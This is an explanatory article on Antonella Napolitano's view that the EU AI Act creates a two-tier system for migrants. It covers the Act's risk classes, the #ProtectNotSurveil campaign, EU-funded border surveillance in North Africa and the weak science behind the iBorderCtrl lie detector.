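# Antonella Napolitano's positions on the EU AI Act and migration

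## Who Antonella Napolitano is and what the AI Act set out to regulate

Antonella Napolitano is an Italian researcher on technology and human rights. She argues that the European Union's AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence (AI) systems according to their risk, protects EU citizens better than people trying to reach Europe. In *AI at Europe's Borders*, a 2024 interview for the German news site netzpolitik.org, she said that exceptions for national security and border control let authorities use technologies on people coming to Europe that they may not use on citizens. She called the result "a two-tier system" and stressed that nobody has accused the people in the lower tier of a crime.

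Napolitano was Europe editor of TechPresident, an online magazine on technology and politics, from 2010 to 2015, according to her speaker biography for the 2024 edition of re:publica, a German conference. Before joining Privacy International, she was also communications manager of the Italian Coalition for Civil Liberties and Rights, where she coordinated a programme on civil liberties in the digital age.

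Napolitano built up her work on migration at Privacy International, a British-based group that challenges surveillance by governments and companies. In 2019 she was a policy officer there, working on cybersecurity and biometrics, according to that year's conference biography, re:publica's *Antonella Napolitano*. She then developed and led the group's work on migration and technology, and later coordinated its partner organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to another conference biography, POINT's *Antonella Napolitano*. In the netzpolitik.org interview she recalled a British case from those years, which Privacy International won because the authorities had acted unlawfully in extracting data from mobile phones. She contrasted it with Germany, where the law permits some of this surveillance and opponents have had to challenge it on constitutional grounds. The contrast helps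 explain why she cares so much about what a statute like the AI Act allows.

She has since worked independently for human rights organisations and newsrooms. Her report for the NGO EuroMed Rights, which the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung dates to July 2023, covers the surveillance technology that the EU funds outside its borders. In 2025 she contributed to a study of technology in alternatives to immigration detention, with the International Detention Coalition, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Antonella Napolitano*. She has made the two-tier argument in her own name, whereas the demands of the campaign to amend the AI Act, in which Privacy International also took part, were collective.

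### Risk tiers and the making of the law

The Act began as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* of 21 April 2021. The Commission, the EU's executive, said the purpose was to improve the internal market, with the same rules in every member state for developing, selling and using AI. The proposal took its method from product safety law, so a system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose. In a presentation titled *Rules on migration, asylum and border management in the AI proposal*, officials from the Commission's home-affairs department, DG HOME, observed that "the same application can be low and high risk" depending on the sector, and called this a double standard. Napolitano is concerned with unequal protection of people rather than the unequal burdens on software that DG HOME objected to.

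The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft lists three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. The announcement on the Commission's website, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), lists four because it splits the bottom level into limited and minimal risk, but the difference is one of presentation. A chatbot counts as limited risk, and people must know they are dealing with a machine, while a spam filter counts as minimal risk and carries no new duties.

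Article 5 of the 2021 draft listed four unacceptable uses of AI that would be prohibited. Two involved distorting people's behaviour in harmful ways, through subliminal techniques or by exploiting age or disability. The third was certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities. The fourth was live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, by law enforcement in public places, with exceptions for finding victims, averting serious threats and pursuing suspects of serious crimes. In *A clear and present danger*, a briefing for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) pointed out that this ban left border and asylum authorities free to use the same technology. They also noted that the draft contained no mechanism for adding to the prohibited list, although the Commission could add to the high-risk list by itself, within set areas. Anyone who wanted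 to ban a use of AI at borders therefore had good reason to push for it before the text was final.

High-risk systems were legal but came with duties. Most fell on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The provider had to manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, document how it worked, keep logs, make human oversight possible and enter it in an EU database. For most systems on the stand-alone list, including border software, the provider would check its own compliance. The Commission reserved outside assessment for remote biometric identification. The authority using the software had fewer duties. As Kilpatrick and Jones read the draft, a border agency mainly had to follow the provider's instructions, feed in relevant data, and suspend the system and report the problem if it saw a risk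 to health or fundamental rights.

Some AI fell outside these tiers. The Commission excluded systems made or used exclusively for military purposes. DG HOME also treated national security as an exception, which is important to Napolitano's later criticism.

The Commission can propose a law like this, but the European Parliament and the Council must both approve it. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each adopt a position on the draft. Their negotiators then work out a common text with the Commission in talks known as trilogues, and both institutions vote on the result. An early step in the Council was the presidency's compromise text of 29 November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Parliament's committees on the internal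 market and civil liberties published a joint draft report on 20 April 2022. Kilpatrick and Jones found improvements in it but objected that its exemptions would leave migration control less closely supervised than other high-risk uses.

The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament settled its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024, according to EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021).

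### Three contested uses and one traveller

Much of the argument over migration concerned migration forecasting, individual risk assessment and emotion recognition. An invented example helps show how they differ. Salma, a nurse from Tunis, wants to spend August with her sister in Marseille. She needs a visa and plans to take the ferry. The technical details below draw on the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, which is Commission guidance on the final Act. Its worked examples also fit the uses debated in 2021.

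Migration forecasting affects Salma first, before she has applied for anything. It uses predictive analytics to estimate where and when groups of people will move or try to cross a border. The estimates are based on aggregate data, such as past crossings, countries of origin and the features of particular routes. An estimate that irregular crossings from the Tunisian coast will rise in August, for example, helps authorities decide where to send officers and patrols. Neither the data nor the estimate includes Salma's name, but if the authorities respond by putting more officers on arrivals from Tunis, she is more likely to meet one.

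When she applies for her visa, an individual risk assessment rates her as a possible security, health or irregular-migration risk. Its inputs include her own application and travel history and any match on a watch list, and it gives her a score, flag or rank. A consulate can use this result to decide how closely to examine her file, and a border guard can use it to decide whether to send her for further checks.

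The EU had concrete plans for such assessments in two databases: the Visa Information System (VIS), for people who need a visa, and the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), for visitors who do not. According to Kilpatrick and Jones, data-mining tools derive "screening rules" from earlier applications, statistics on overstays and refusals of entry, national authorities' information on security risks, and epidemic warnings from health bodies. The system then applies these rules to new applicants to pick out people whom the authorities had no previous reason to suspect. The system may flag Salma even if she has always kept to her visa conditions, because she shares some characteristics with people who did not.

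At the port in Marseille, the flag sends Salma to an interview room, where the officer has an emotion recognition system. The Commission's 2021 definition of these systems covered AI that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and the migration list separately mentioned polygraphs and similar tools. The system analyses Salma's face, voice and answers and produces an indicator of how credible she seems, which the officer can weigh in deciding whether to believe her and let her in. If the software treats a tired passenger's nervousness as a sign of deceit, she may find the result hard to challenge. Petra Molnar, a researcher on migration technology at York University in Canada, wrote in *The EU's AI Act and its Human Rights Impacts on People Crossing Borders* (2022) that AI polygraphs can be discriminatory and inaccurate because they rest on doubtful assumptions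 about human behaviour.

This last use was also the furthest from everyday practice. DG HOME called it a "hypothetical case" and mentioned only iBorderCTRL, an EU-funded research project on lie detection. Molnar cited the same project as evidence that governments want the technology. Both can be right, because a pilot can show interest in a technology that is not in routine use.

### How the 2021 proposal classed them

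Article 5 of the proposal banned none of the three uses as such. Two of them fell under the migration, asylum and border control section (point 7) of Annex III, the list of high-risk systems.

| Use | Class in the 2021 proposal | Specific duty to tell the person |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk assessment | High-risk, point 7(b) | None in Article 52 |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk, point 7(a) | Yes, Article 52(2) |
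| Migration forecasting | Not listed | None |

Point 7 also listed tools that check travel documents and tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. The Commission explained in the recitals, which give a law's reasons, that people in these procedures are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions. Napolitano starts from a similar view, but the Commission used it to argue for safeguards, while she has said that border surveillance systems should not exist in the first place.

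The European Commission stated in recital 41 of its proposal that classifying a system as high-risk did not make it lawful under other EU or national law, and gave polygraphs and emotion detection as an example. A border force that wanted to question Salma with a lie detector would still have needed a separate legal basis, and would have had to tell her about the system. Kilpatrick and Jones read an exemption for criminal investigations as applying to this duty to inform, but the wording of Article 52(2) in the proposal limits the exemption to biometric categorisation, software that sorts people by traits such as age or ethnic origin.

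Molnar included predictive analytics among the high-risk migration systems that the Act recognised, but point 7 has no such entry. DG HOME regarded comparable tools as low-risk. Officials wrote that if a system for predicting border crossings is wrong, the authority puts its resources in the wrong place, and if a system for rating routes works badly, officers check people on the wrong routes. On this view, a tool becomes high-risk when it evaluates a particular person.

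That reasoning deals only with inaccurate forecasts. Molnar worried about how authorities use forecasts, including accurate ones. A correct prediction of departures can help a coast guard stop boats before anyone aboard can claim asylum. Better accuracy doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. This is a strong objection to treating forecasts as harmless resource planning, though its strength in a given case depends on evidence that a forecast guided an interception.

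The 2021 text's classifications divided people into two tiers less than one might expect. Point 7(b) covered any "natural person" entering a member state, and DG HOME noted that both risk assessment and emotion recognition could apply to EU citizens as well as foreigners. The draft also classed police lie detectors and police assessments of individuals' risk of offending as high-risk, so it did not forbid these uses inside the EU while permitting them at the border. The public would get less information about systems used in law enforcement or migration control, because providers did not have to put their instructions for use in the EU database.

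The transitional rules contained a sharper difference. AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases would be exempt from the Act if they were in service within a year of the date it began to apply, unless a later change to the databases' own laws significantly altered the AI's design or purpose. One of DG HOME's objectives was to avoid delays to these databases. They included VIS and ETIAS, the two systems with plans for automated risk assessment, which assess foreign nationals. Salma's visa score belonged to a category that the Commission itself considered high-risk, but the software that produced it could have gone into service without having to meet any of the Act's high-risk duties.

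## The campaign for bans, 2021 to mid-2023

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, began coordinating a broad civil-society coalition on the AI Act in 2020, before the Commission had published it. A smaller working group, at first without a fixed membership, took up migration. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Sarah Chander, who worked at EDRi during the campaign, recalled that the group collected cases of harm from AI in European migration control and drafted joint amendments, building on Molnar's research. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, said that EU policymakers and even some digital rights campaigners told the group that migration was not a digital rights issue.

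In November 2021 a joint call, Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*, asked lawmakers to add predictive analytics of migration to the high-risk list. Kilpatrick and Jones wrote their May 2022 briefing to accompany the campaigners' amendments, so it is both a campaign document and a legal analysis. That July, a brief from the German Marshall Fund (2022), an American think tank, still called for more discussion of which border technologies the EU should ban and which it should class as high-risk. The campaigners set out their own position on that question in December.

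### What the December 2022 statement asked for

Access Now, EDRi, the Refugee Law Lab at York University and the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) drafted the joint statement. Amnesty International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* (2022) lists 163 organisations and 29 individuals as signatories, or 192 in all. The real total is slightly lower because at least two organisations appear twice. Privacy International's *Joint statement* gives the total as 192 organisations, which includes the individuals. The signatories included refugee councils, digital rights groups, sex workers' organisations and a British union of app drivers and couriers.

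The signatories wanted to add several uses of AI in migration to the list of prohibited practices. One was authorities' use of migration forecasting "to interdict, curtail and prevent migration". They feared that non-EU countries acting as Europe's gatekeepers would use the predictions to stop people before they could seek asylum. That could expose people to refoulement, the return of someone to a place where they face persecution or other serious harm.

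The signatories also asked for a ban on individual risk assessments and profiling. In their view, these systems are "inherently discriminatory" because they judge people in advance by factors outside their control or by inferences from personal characteristics. They added that this violates the presumption of innocence and can lead to unlawful detention or unfair restrictions on the right to work or to healthcare.

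The signatories wanted to ban emotion recognition because they considered AI lie detectors pseudo-scientific. They also wanted to ban biometric categorisation, and said that software that picks out "suspicious" people by their appearance automates racial prejudice. The third ban they wanted was on remote biometric identification at borders and in and around detention centres. They argued that authorities could scan border areas to deter or intercept people who have a right to ask for asylum.

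Their second demand concerned the high-risk list, where they wanted three additions:

- Biometric identification systems such as mobile fingerprint scanners. Officers use these for identity checks at borders and inside the EU, and the signatories said that skin colour or ethnicity often stands in for migration status when officers decide whom to check.
- AI for border surveillance, including drones and thermal cameras. The signatories said that it can worsen violence and help authorities carry out pushbacks, in which they force people back across a border without examining their claims.
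- Migration forecasting in general. A wrong estimate of arrivals can leave a country unprepared to receive people, and make it harder for them to get protection.

The last of these is a good answer to DG HOME, whose officials had treated a wrong forecast as a problem of misplaced resources. The signatories agreed that forecasts influence where resources go, and pointed out that asylum seekers suffer when resources are in the wrong place.

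The third demand was to apply the Act's rules to the EU's large migration databases. Besides ETIAS, the signatories named Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' data, and the Schengen Information System, through which police and border guards share alerts. They wrote that the large databases would together have room for more than 300 million records, and that exempting them would create a "double-standard" in fundamental rights based on migration status. They overstated the exemption by calling it "blanket", because the draft exempted only systems in place before a cut-off date. But the EU planned to profile all visa and travel-authorisation applicants within a few years, so some of the most important systems had a good chance of being in place in time to be exempt.

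The fourth demand was for transparency and oversight, because people subject to border AI have little power against the authorities using it. Authorities would have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it and publish the result. They would also have to register their use of AI in migration control in the EU database. People would gain the right to complain and to receive an explanation and a remedy. For Salma, the nurse applying for a visa, registration would at least let a lawyer find out that the consulate used scoring software, and the right to an explanation could then help her challenge the score.

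### Why bans rather than safeguards

The Commission reserved its bans for uses it considered contrary to EU values. For other AI, it wanted only the minimum rules needed to address the risks without unduly holding back the technology. It put border software in this second group and argued that accuracy, non-discrimination and transparency were especially important there. It relied on the high-risk duties to secure those qualities, while existing asylum and data protection law continued to apply. This approach also leaves room for practical uses, such as forecasts of arrivals that can help a reception agency find enough beds and interpreters. The campaigners implicitly accepted this when they asked for such forecasts to be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

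They wanted bans elsewhere because they believed some risks could "never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards". This argument is most convincing for emotion recognition. If software cannot tell from Salma's face whether she is lying, better logs will not help her, and the officer overseeing the system can only review a worthless indicator.

Like Molnar, the campaigners objected to what authorities do with migration forecasts. But a ban that depends on purpose is hard to enforce, because the same forecast can go to both a reception agency and a coast guard, and a provider could declare that its product was for planning. The signatories did not explain how a regulator would determine a product's actual purpose.

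The campaigners' case against individual risk assessment was weaker than they made it sound. The proposed ban covered both watch-list matches, which concern the traveller herself, and rules drawn from other people's overstays. EU visa policy already sorts travellers by nationality, and a consular officer without software also has to guess who will go home on time. Campaigners can reply that software repeats the same guess across millions of applications and makes it harder to contest. That is a good reason for strict limits, but it doesn't show that every such system is inherently discriminatory.

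Some critics distrust the language of risk altogether. *Risking Lives*, an academic report on border technology, describes how promoters of border surveillance justify investment in it by portraying migrants as a risk to Europe, and how the AI Act then sorts the technology into classes of risk. To people who reject that portrayal of migrants, safeguards look like a way to perfect a system that should not exist.

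### The launch of #ProtectNotSurveil

The four organisations that had drafted the statement launched the #ProtectNotSurveil website on 9 February 2023. Access Now timed its announcement for a week when Parliament's committees were negotiating the list of prohibited practices, and repeated the main calls for bans from December. In the announcement, Rodelli said that profiling and forecasting tools could lead to more deaths at the EU's borders, though it gave no example of a forecast having done so.

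The coalition grew directly out of the December statement. The European AI & Society Fund's interview lists 14 organisations, including Privacy International and EuroMed Rights, and three academics as members. Nearly all of them had drafted or supported the statement. At the time of the interview, after the Act had passed, a core group of four led the work: Rodelli; Chander, who had moved to the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice; Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi; and Alyna Smith of PICUM.

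As the vote in Parliament approached, Chander and Smith (2023) argued for bans in *As AI Act vote nears*, published by Euronews.

### Parliament's position of June 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It met many of the campaigners' demands but rejected two of the bans they most wanted.

| Use of AI | Campaigners' demand, December 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
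|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Ban in border management, law enforcement, workplaces and education |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban | Ban where it sorts people by sensitive or protected traits |
| Remote biometric identification | Ban at borders and around detention centres | Ban on live use in publicly accessible spaces |
| Individual risk assessment | Ban | High-risk |
| Migration forecasting | Ban when used to stop migration, otherwise high-risk | High-risk |
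| Border surveillance | High-risk | High-risk if it detects, recognises or identifies people |
| AI in the large databases | Same rules as other high-risk systems | Existing systems to comply within four years of the Act's entry into force |

Under this text, the officer in Marseille could no longer have used emotion recognition on Salma. The consulate could still have scored her visa application, subject to the high-risk duties. The ban on live facial recognition was broader than the Commission's because it applied to all users and had no exceptions for the police. It still fell short of the campaigners' demand because it covered only publicly accessible spaces, which do not include closed detention centres.

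Parliament also adopted much of what the campaigners wanted on oversight. Its text required fundamental rights impact assessments for most high-risk systems, made public authorities register their use of such systems, and gave people a right to complain and to ask for an explanation.

Parliament's version would therefore have protected migrants better than the Commission's draft, but in one important respect it would have widened the gap between them and people inside the EU. The Commission had classed both police predictions of who will offend and border assessments of individual travellers as high-risk. Parliament banned the police predictions if they were based on profiling, but left the border assessments legal. Salma, whom nobody suspected of anything, would have lacked a protection against profiling that a suspect in Marseille had.

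The coalition's reaction was mixed. A copy of its website, Protect Not Surveil, lists two press releases on Parliament's decisions. In one title, the coalition welcomes Parliament's endorsement of "protections against AI in migration". In the other, it calls the vote historic but says the ban on dangerous surveillance did not extend to "migrant people at the borders". Smith later told the European AI & Society Fund that she was proud of what the coalition had achieved in Parliament, whose position reflected many of its demands. Both reactions are fair, since Parliament had classified forecasting and border surveillance as high-risk but had not adopted the ban on risk assessment.

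In July, during the trilogues, a wider group of organisations urged the negotiators in a joint statement to put fundamental rights first, and warned that AI was being used to violate the right to claim asylum (Amnesty International, *EU Trilogues*, 2023).

### What the coalition does now

After condemning the final Act in a March 2024 statement that EDRi published, the coalition turned to other EU laws. In February 2025 it asked legislators to reject new powers for Europol, the EU's police agency, which the Commission had proposed as part of a package against migrant smuggling. In its position paper, which Statewatch summarises in *EU digital and migrant rights groups call for full rejection*, the coalition argued that the package would only worsen the criminalisation of people on the move. In EDRi's *The EU must stop the digitalisation of the deportation regime* (2025), it called on the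 Commission to withdraw its proposed Return Regulation, arguing that the regulation would expand detention, deportation and digital surveillance. It has also opposed plans to extend the surveillance capacities of Frontex, the EU's border agency, whose mandate the Commission set out to reform in 2026.

Protect Not Surveil's newest project is an interactive website, *Digital Borders Exposed*. Access Now announced its online launch in November 2026. Visitors can look up which surveillance technologies the EU's migration policies have introduced, where authorities use them, for what political purpose and under which law. Six coalition members wrote the content, with funding from the University of Warwick. A member of the Greek Forum of Migrants gave feedback, a small step towards the closer ties with migrant-led groups that Chander had described as a goal.

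### Napolitano's own part

No known source lists Napolitano as a member of the coalition or records a statement by her on the AI Act in 2021 or 2022. She is not among the individual signatories of the December statement or in the credits of Digital Borders Exposed. Her biographies for re:publica, POINT and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung mention no role in the campaign.

Privacy International, her former employer, supported the drafting of the December statement, signed it and joined the coalition. Napolitano had developed and led its work on migration, but her biographies do not give the date she left, so it is unclear whether she still worked there when it signed. Even if she did, these were the organisation's positions.

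Her clearest link to the coalition is her 2023 study of border externalisation, which the copy of the coalition's website lists among its resources under the name of EuroMed Rights. The listing shows that campaigners found her research useful, but not that she helped set their demands.

Napolitano's stated view on border surveillance also goes further than the signatories' did. They asked the EU to class AI-equipped drones and thermal cameras as high-risk, which would have left them legal, while she has said that such systems should not exist. The campaigners had, however, already expressed the central idea in her criticism of the Act in December 2022, when they wrote of a double standard based on migration status. She described the law as a two-tier system more than a year later.

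## Her 2023 report on surveillance beyond the EU's borders

In July 2023, during the trilogues on the AI Act, EuroMed Rights published Napolitano's *Artificial Intelligence: The New Frontier of the EU's Border Externalisation Strategy*. Border externalisation means paying, equipping or training other countries to control migration before people reach the EU. Napolitano told Boccato (2023), in *Less visible walls*, that she had examined how the EU used its funds, including money meant for development, to expand border surveillance. She covered Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia.

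She concentrated on two EU funds. The Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, set up in 2015 to tackle irregular migration and its causes, grew to about €5 billion and could take on new commitments until the end of 2021. NDICI–Global Europe, the EU's main budget for aid to other countries, dates from 2021 and is worth €79.5 billion, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Outsourcing surveillance* (2025), a feature that Napolitano based on her report. The EU aims to spend about a tenth of it, or roughly €8 billion, on migration and forced displacement.

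In its factsheet on the report, EuroMed Rights calls for "responsible technology transfer" but makes no demand about the AI Act. Napolitano connected the report to the Act in interviews. In Middle East Eye's *North Africa a 'testing ground' for EU surveillance technology*, she said that people on the move outside the EU lack the same rights "by design". In September 2023 she told Boccato that the EU paid a very different kind of attention to risks for its citizens than to risks for everyone else. She called this a two-tier system, and did so again in 2024.

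### From development money to new migration

Napolitano argues that the EU spends development money on border control, and that the equipment and training this pays for strengthen police and security forces. She says these forces then use both against activists and journalists, and that the resulting instability makes more people leave.

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU trust fund for Africa* (2024) supports her on the use of development money. Under international rules, aid must mainly serve the welfare of developing countries, and donors should not use it to push their own migration agendas. The Commission reported all the trust fund's money as aid. The auditors sampled 16 projects and found three with activities that did not qualify, because they supported border control at least partly in the donors' interest or delivered ineligible goods. But the trust fund also paid for much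 besides border control, including work on a seafront promenade in Benghazi and a Roman theatre at Sabratha, and the auditors complained that the Commission had spread the money too widely.

Napolitano adds that this funding gives both sides leverage. The EU makes its support partly dependent on cooperation over migration, and in the Western Balkans, failing to cooperate can make it harder for a country to join the EU. Recipient governments can also use migration to put pressure on the EU.

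There is also good evidence that the EU has equipped and trained security forces. The trust fund spent €11.5 million on drones, cameras, surveillance software and an IMSI catcher for Niger, according to *Drones in Niger and radar in the Mediterranean* (Rijtano, 2023). An IMSI catcher imitates a phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their location. Middle East Eye reported that another €15 million went on training "cyber specialists" in Algeria, Egypt, Libya and Tunisia in online surveillance and extracting data from devices. These skills can be used on anyone's phone, so Salma, the nurse from Tunis, might never leave home and still live under a police force that the EU paid to train in searching phones.

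There was little evidence in 2023 that governments had used these tools against their critics. Napolitano's main example was Algeria, where CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, taught officers digital surveillance techniques in April 2019, during mass protests. Pro-government groups later spread disinformation online. She told Rijtano that she did not know whether the Algerian authorities had used the courses against irregular migration, and described the link with the protests as "a temporal coincidence". Middle East Eye went further, writing that governments had used EU equipment and training against their own populations.

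Napolitano cites a stronger, later case in her 2025 feature for the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Al Jazeera reported in February 2024 that a Senegalese security unit had violently suppressed protests. The unit was supposed to fight crime near the border with Mali, and a €74 million project under the trust fund had helped create, equip and train it. Napolitano also cites a media investigation from May 2024 into round-ups of Black people in Morocco, Mauritania and Tunisia, whom the authorities left in the desert. The journalists matched vehicles used in these operations to vehicles that European countries had supplied. The Senegalese case directly supports her claim about the repression of dissent, while the desert expulsions show harm to migrants and to Black residents, some of whom had legal status.

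The last step, from repression to more migration, is an inference. Napolitano called it a "paradox" of externalisation, but she did not measure it in her feature or her interviews. Showing it would require evidence that people left because of repression that EU support had made possible. The EU cannot show the opposite either, because the auditors found too little data to tell whether the trust fund had reduced the causes of migration.

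Recent figures from Tunisia weaken her claim, at least in the short run. Under an agreement signed in July 2023, the EU and its member states mobilised €105 million for interceptions at sea and border control, according to Human Rights Watch's *A blueprint for complicity* (2026). Amnesty International's *EU/Tunisia* cites a 97% decrease in irregular arrivals to Italy since 2023. The agreement may not explain the whole fall, and the figure excludes people whom Tunisian forces catch and expel to Libya or Algeria. Instability could also take years to have any effect. Still, the fall is evidence against a broader claim in EuroMed Rights' *The (human) cost of Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance technology in migration*, that security tools and technology "do not stop migration".

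### A border project in Libya

Napolitano describes a project called Support to Integrated Border and Migration Management in Libya, to which she says the trust fund contributed more than €42 million. EU Neighbours South's *EU adopts €46 million programme to support integrated migration and border management* (2017) gives a total of €46 million, and Italy's co-financing may account for the difference. Italy's interior ministry ran the project, which supplied Libyan authorities with patrol boats, satellite radios, other equipment and training. Its stated aims included stopping irregular crossings and rescuing people at sea and in the desert, according to the EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa's *Support to Integrated border and migration management in Libya*. The EU also said the project would contribute to Libya's stability, while Napolitano expects such projects to have the opposite effect.

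The project's plan called for Italian officers to monitor how the Libyans used the equipment, and for Libyan officials to pass strict vetting before they could benefit. The European Court of Auditors saw insufficient evidence that either safeguard had been applied since the project began in 2018. Training for a later phase was supposed to cover human rights law, but the only course material the auditors received was a 30-minute presentation on search and rescue for six senior officials.

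The auditors identified risks of EU support in Libya that the project documents had left out. For example, people other than the intended recipients could use the equipment, and EU-funded facilities and vehicles may have made it easier to send migrants to overcrowded detention centres. The auditors could not visit one EU-funded landing point because its ownership had changed.

The payments, the equipment and the weak checks are therefore well documented. Napolitano's feature reports no case of Libyan forces using this project's equipment against journalists or activists, and gives no evidence that anyone left Libya as a result. Her concerns about data misuse and privacy in this project are about possible harm.

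EU funding doesn't always result in equipment. In 2020 the Commission added €10 million to a project in Tunisia for a surveillance system along the entire coast. The tender fell through in 2023, and the remaining €5 million became available for other purchases. Totals of EU surveillance spending based on project announcements could therefore include a system that Tunisia never received.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

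Napolitano also criticises the EU for funding such projects without properly assessing their effects on human rights. Six organisations (five in Napolitano's feature), including Privacy International and Access Now, had complained about this to the European Ombudsman on 19 October 2021. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions and can make recommendations, but cannot overturn their decisions. According to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*, the complainants wanted the Ombudsman to confirm that the EU must assess human rights risks before transferring surveillance capabilities, and to rule that failing to do so was maladministration.

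The Commission replied that no rule required it to carry out such an assessment in advance. It said that its staff considered human rights from the start of each project, that experts reviewed proposals, and that it could suspend funding after violations. It believed that the governments receiving the support bore the main responsibility. It had also told one complainant that it had no mandate to monitor how those governments used the tools after a project ended.

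European Ombudsman Emily O'Reilly rejected the claim that these measures were enough in her *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, dated 28 November 2022. Her team had examined documents for 20 projects, and the documents for only three of them identified a concrete human rights risk and proposed ways to reduce it. Most of the risk analysis dealt with practical obstacles to completing the projects. O'Reilly pointed out that funds are suspended only after the harm has happened, and that suspension did not appear possible for projects that transfer technology or skills. She suggested that future trust fund projects include a separate human rights assessment with measures to reduce the risks.

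Napolitano dates the decision to December 2022 and describes its substance accurately. The complainants publicised it that month under a headline that went further than O'Reilly had, FIDH's *European Ombudsman finds Commission failed to protect human rights* (2022). O'Reilly found "shortcomings" in how the Commission assessed risks, but did not use the word maladministration in her conclusion. She also did not address whether the EU should have transferred the technology at all. Napolitano's legal position is close to the Commission's, since she writes that human rights impact assessments are recommended but not required. She notes that EU data protection law does require a separate assessment when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk.

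The problem continued after the decision. In 2024 the auditors found that most of the project plans they sampled mentioned no human rights risks. In its reply to a later Ombudsman inquiry into the agreement with Tunisia, the European Commission has since promised new guidance for migration projects and a formal procedure for human rights complaints. But it declined O'Reilly's suggestion that it publish a summary of its risk assessment for Tunisia, because such assessments are confidential, so outsiders still cannot check whether it foresaw the abuses that human rights groups report there.

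### Prediction, profiling and lie detection

In her September 2023 interview with Boccato, Napolitano said that border technology was moving towards prediction, risk assessment and profiling, and that these systems "are biased". She also said that lie detectors and emotion recognition lacked solid scientific grounds.

Her claim about bias is plausible but too general. According to Rijtano, the EU-funded forecasting tool EUMigraTool was designed to draw on television reports, online news and social media. News organisations cover some routes and nationalities more than others, so the tool's forecasts could have the same gaps. Showing that they do would require comparing its errors across routes or groups, and Napolitano gave no such figures. AI also promises greater efficiency in areas such as visa processing and integration support, according to Honkonen's (2025) report for the Council of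 Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, *Artificial intelligence and migration*.

Her claim about lie detection is easier to test, because researchers have examined iBorderCtrl in detail. The EU funded this project to try out automated border interviews in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Nobile (2024) explains in *La vulnerabilità del migrante nell'era delle smart-borders e delle tecnologie lie-detecting* that travellers first entered details about themselves and their trip, which the system checked against databases. An animated border guard then questioned them on video, and became sterner if the software flagged a possible lie. The software cut the video into one-second clips and measured 38 features in each, such as blinking, blushing and head movements. It classified the behaviour as truthful or deceptive, and the result fed into a risk rating for human guards.

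The developers trained this software on 32 people, who each played either a truthful or a deceptive traveller and answered 13 questions. This produced 416 answers and many more clips, but clips of the same person resemble one another, so the software had only 32 separate people to learn from. Since each person kept to one role, the software could have labelled clips correctly by recognising the person's face or habits, without detecting lies. A fair test needs people whom the software has never seen, and Nobile doubts that the team ran one before the pilots. Most participants were European men, so in any case the results would be weak evidence of how well the software works on women or people of colour.

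The theory behind the software is also disputed. It relied on microexpressions, very brief facial movements that its developers treated as signs of deceit. Some psychologists think these movements may reflect suppressed emotion instead, and studies have found that emotional expression depends on culture and social setting. More powerful software would not settle the matter, because its developers would still need to know which travellers had lied at a real border, and they often have no independent way to find out.

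Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many people. Suppose it correctly classified 90% of liars and 90% of honest travellers, and that one traveller in 100 lied. Out of 1,000 travellers, it would flag nine of the ten liars and 99 of the 990 honest people. About 92% of those flagged would be telling the truth.

The evidence on iBorderCtrl supports Napolitano's claim that the existing science was weak, though one badly tested project cannot show that nobody will ever build a working lie detector. The project also illustrates her complaint that private developers make scrutiny harder. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, later a member of the European Parliament, asked for its ethical and legal documents, and the EU agency responsible refused in order to protect the developers' commercial interests. He won partial access in the EU's General Court in 2021. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment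 in 2023, ruling that publishing the project's results had satisfied the public interest.

### How much of it is AI

Despite the title of her report, many of the projects that Napolitano discusses have little to do with AI.

| Recipient | EU funding | What it paid for | Does it use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | More than €42 million | Patrol boats, satellite radios, training | No sign of it |
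| Niger | €11.5 million | Drones, cameras, surveillance software, IMSI catcher | Possibly, in the drones or software |
| Algeria, Egypt, Libya and Tunisia | €15 million | Training in online surveillance and data extraction | No sign of it |
| Senegal | €28 million | National biometric identification system | Probably, to match biometric data |

A stricter AI Act would not have stopped the EU from supplying a patrol boat or an IMSI catcher, because neither needs AI to work. The Act also has no rules on exporting equipment that does contain AI. When EuroMed Rights launched the report, it said that deploying AI to manage migration contributes to instability in the region, but the projects in the table support a claim about surveillance and policing much better than one about AI.

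The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh cites Napolitano's report in its March 2026 study, *How EU Funding and Exports of High-risk AI Systems*, and calls it "likely" that some EU-funded migration systems in the region use AI. It reasons that the EU uses such systems at its own borders, that some funded projects involve technologies such as facial recognition gates, and that local regulation is weak. The funded projects are the best evidence, since the EU's practice at its own borders is only an analogy and weak regulation shows only that governments could use AI freely.

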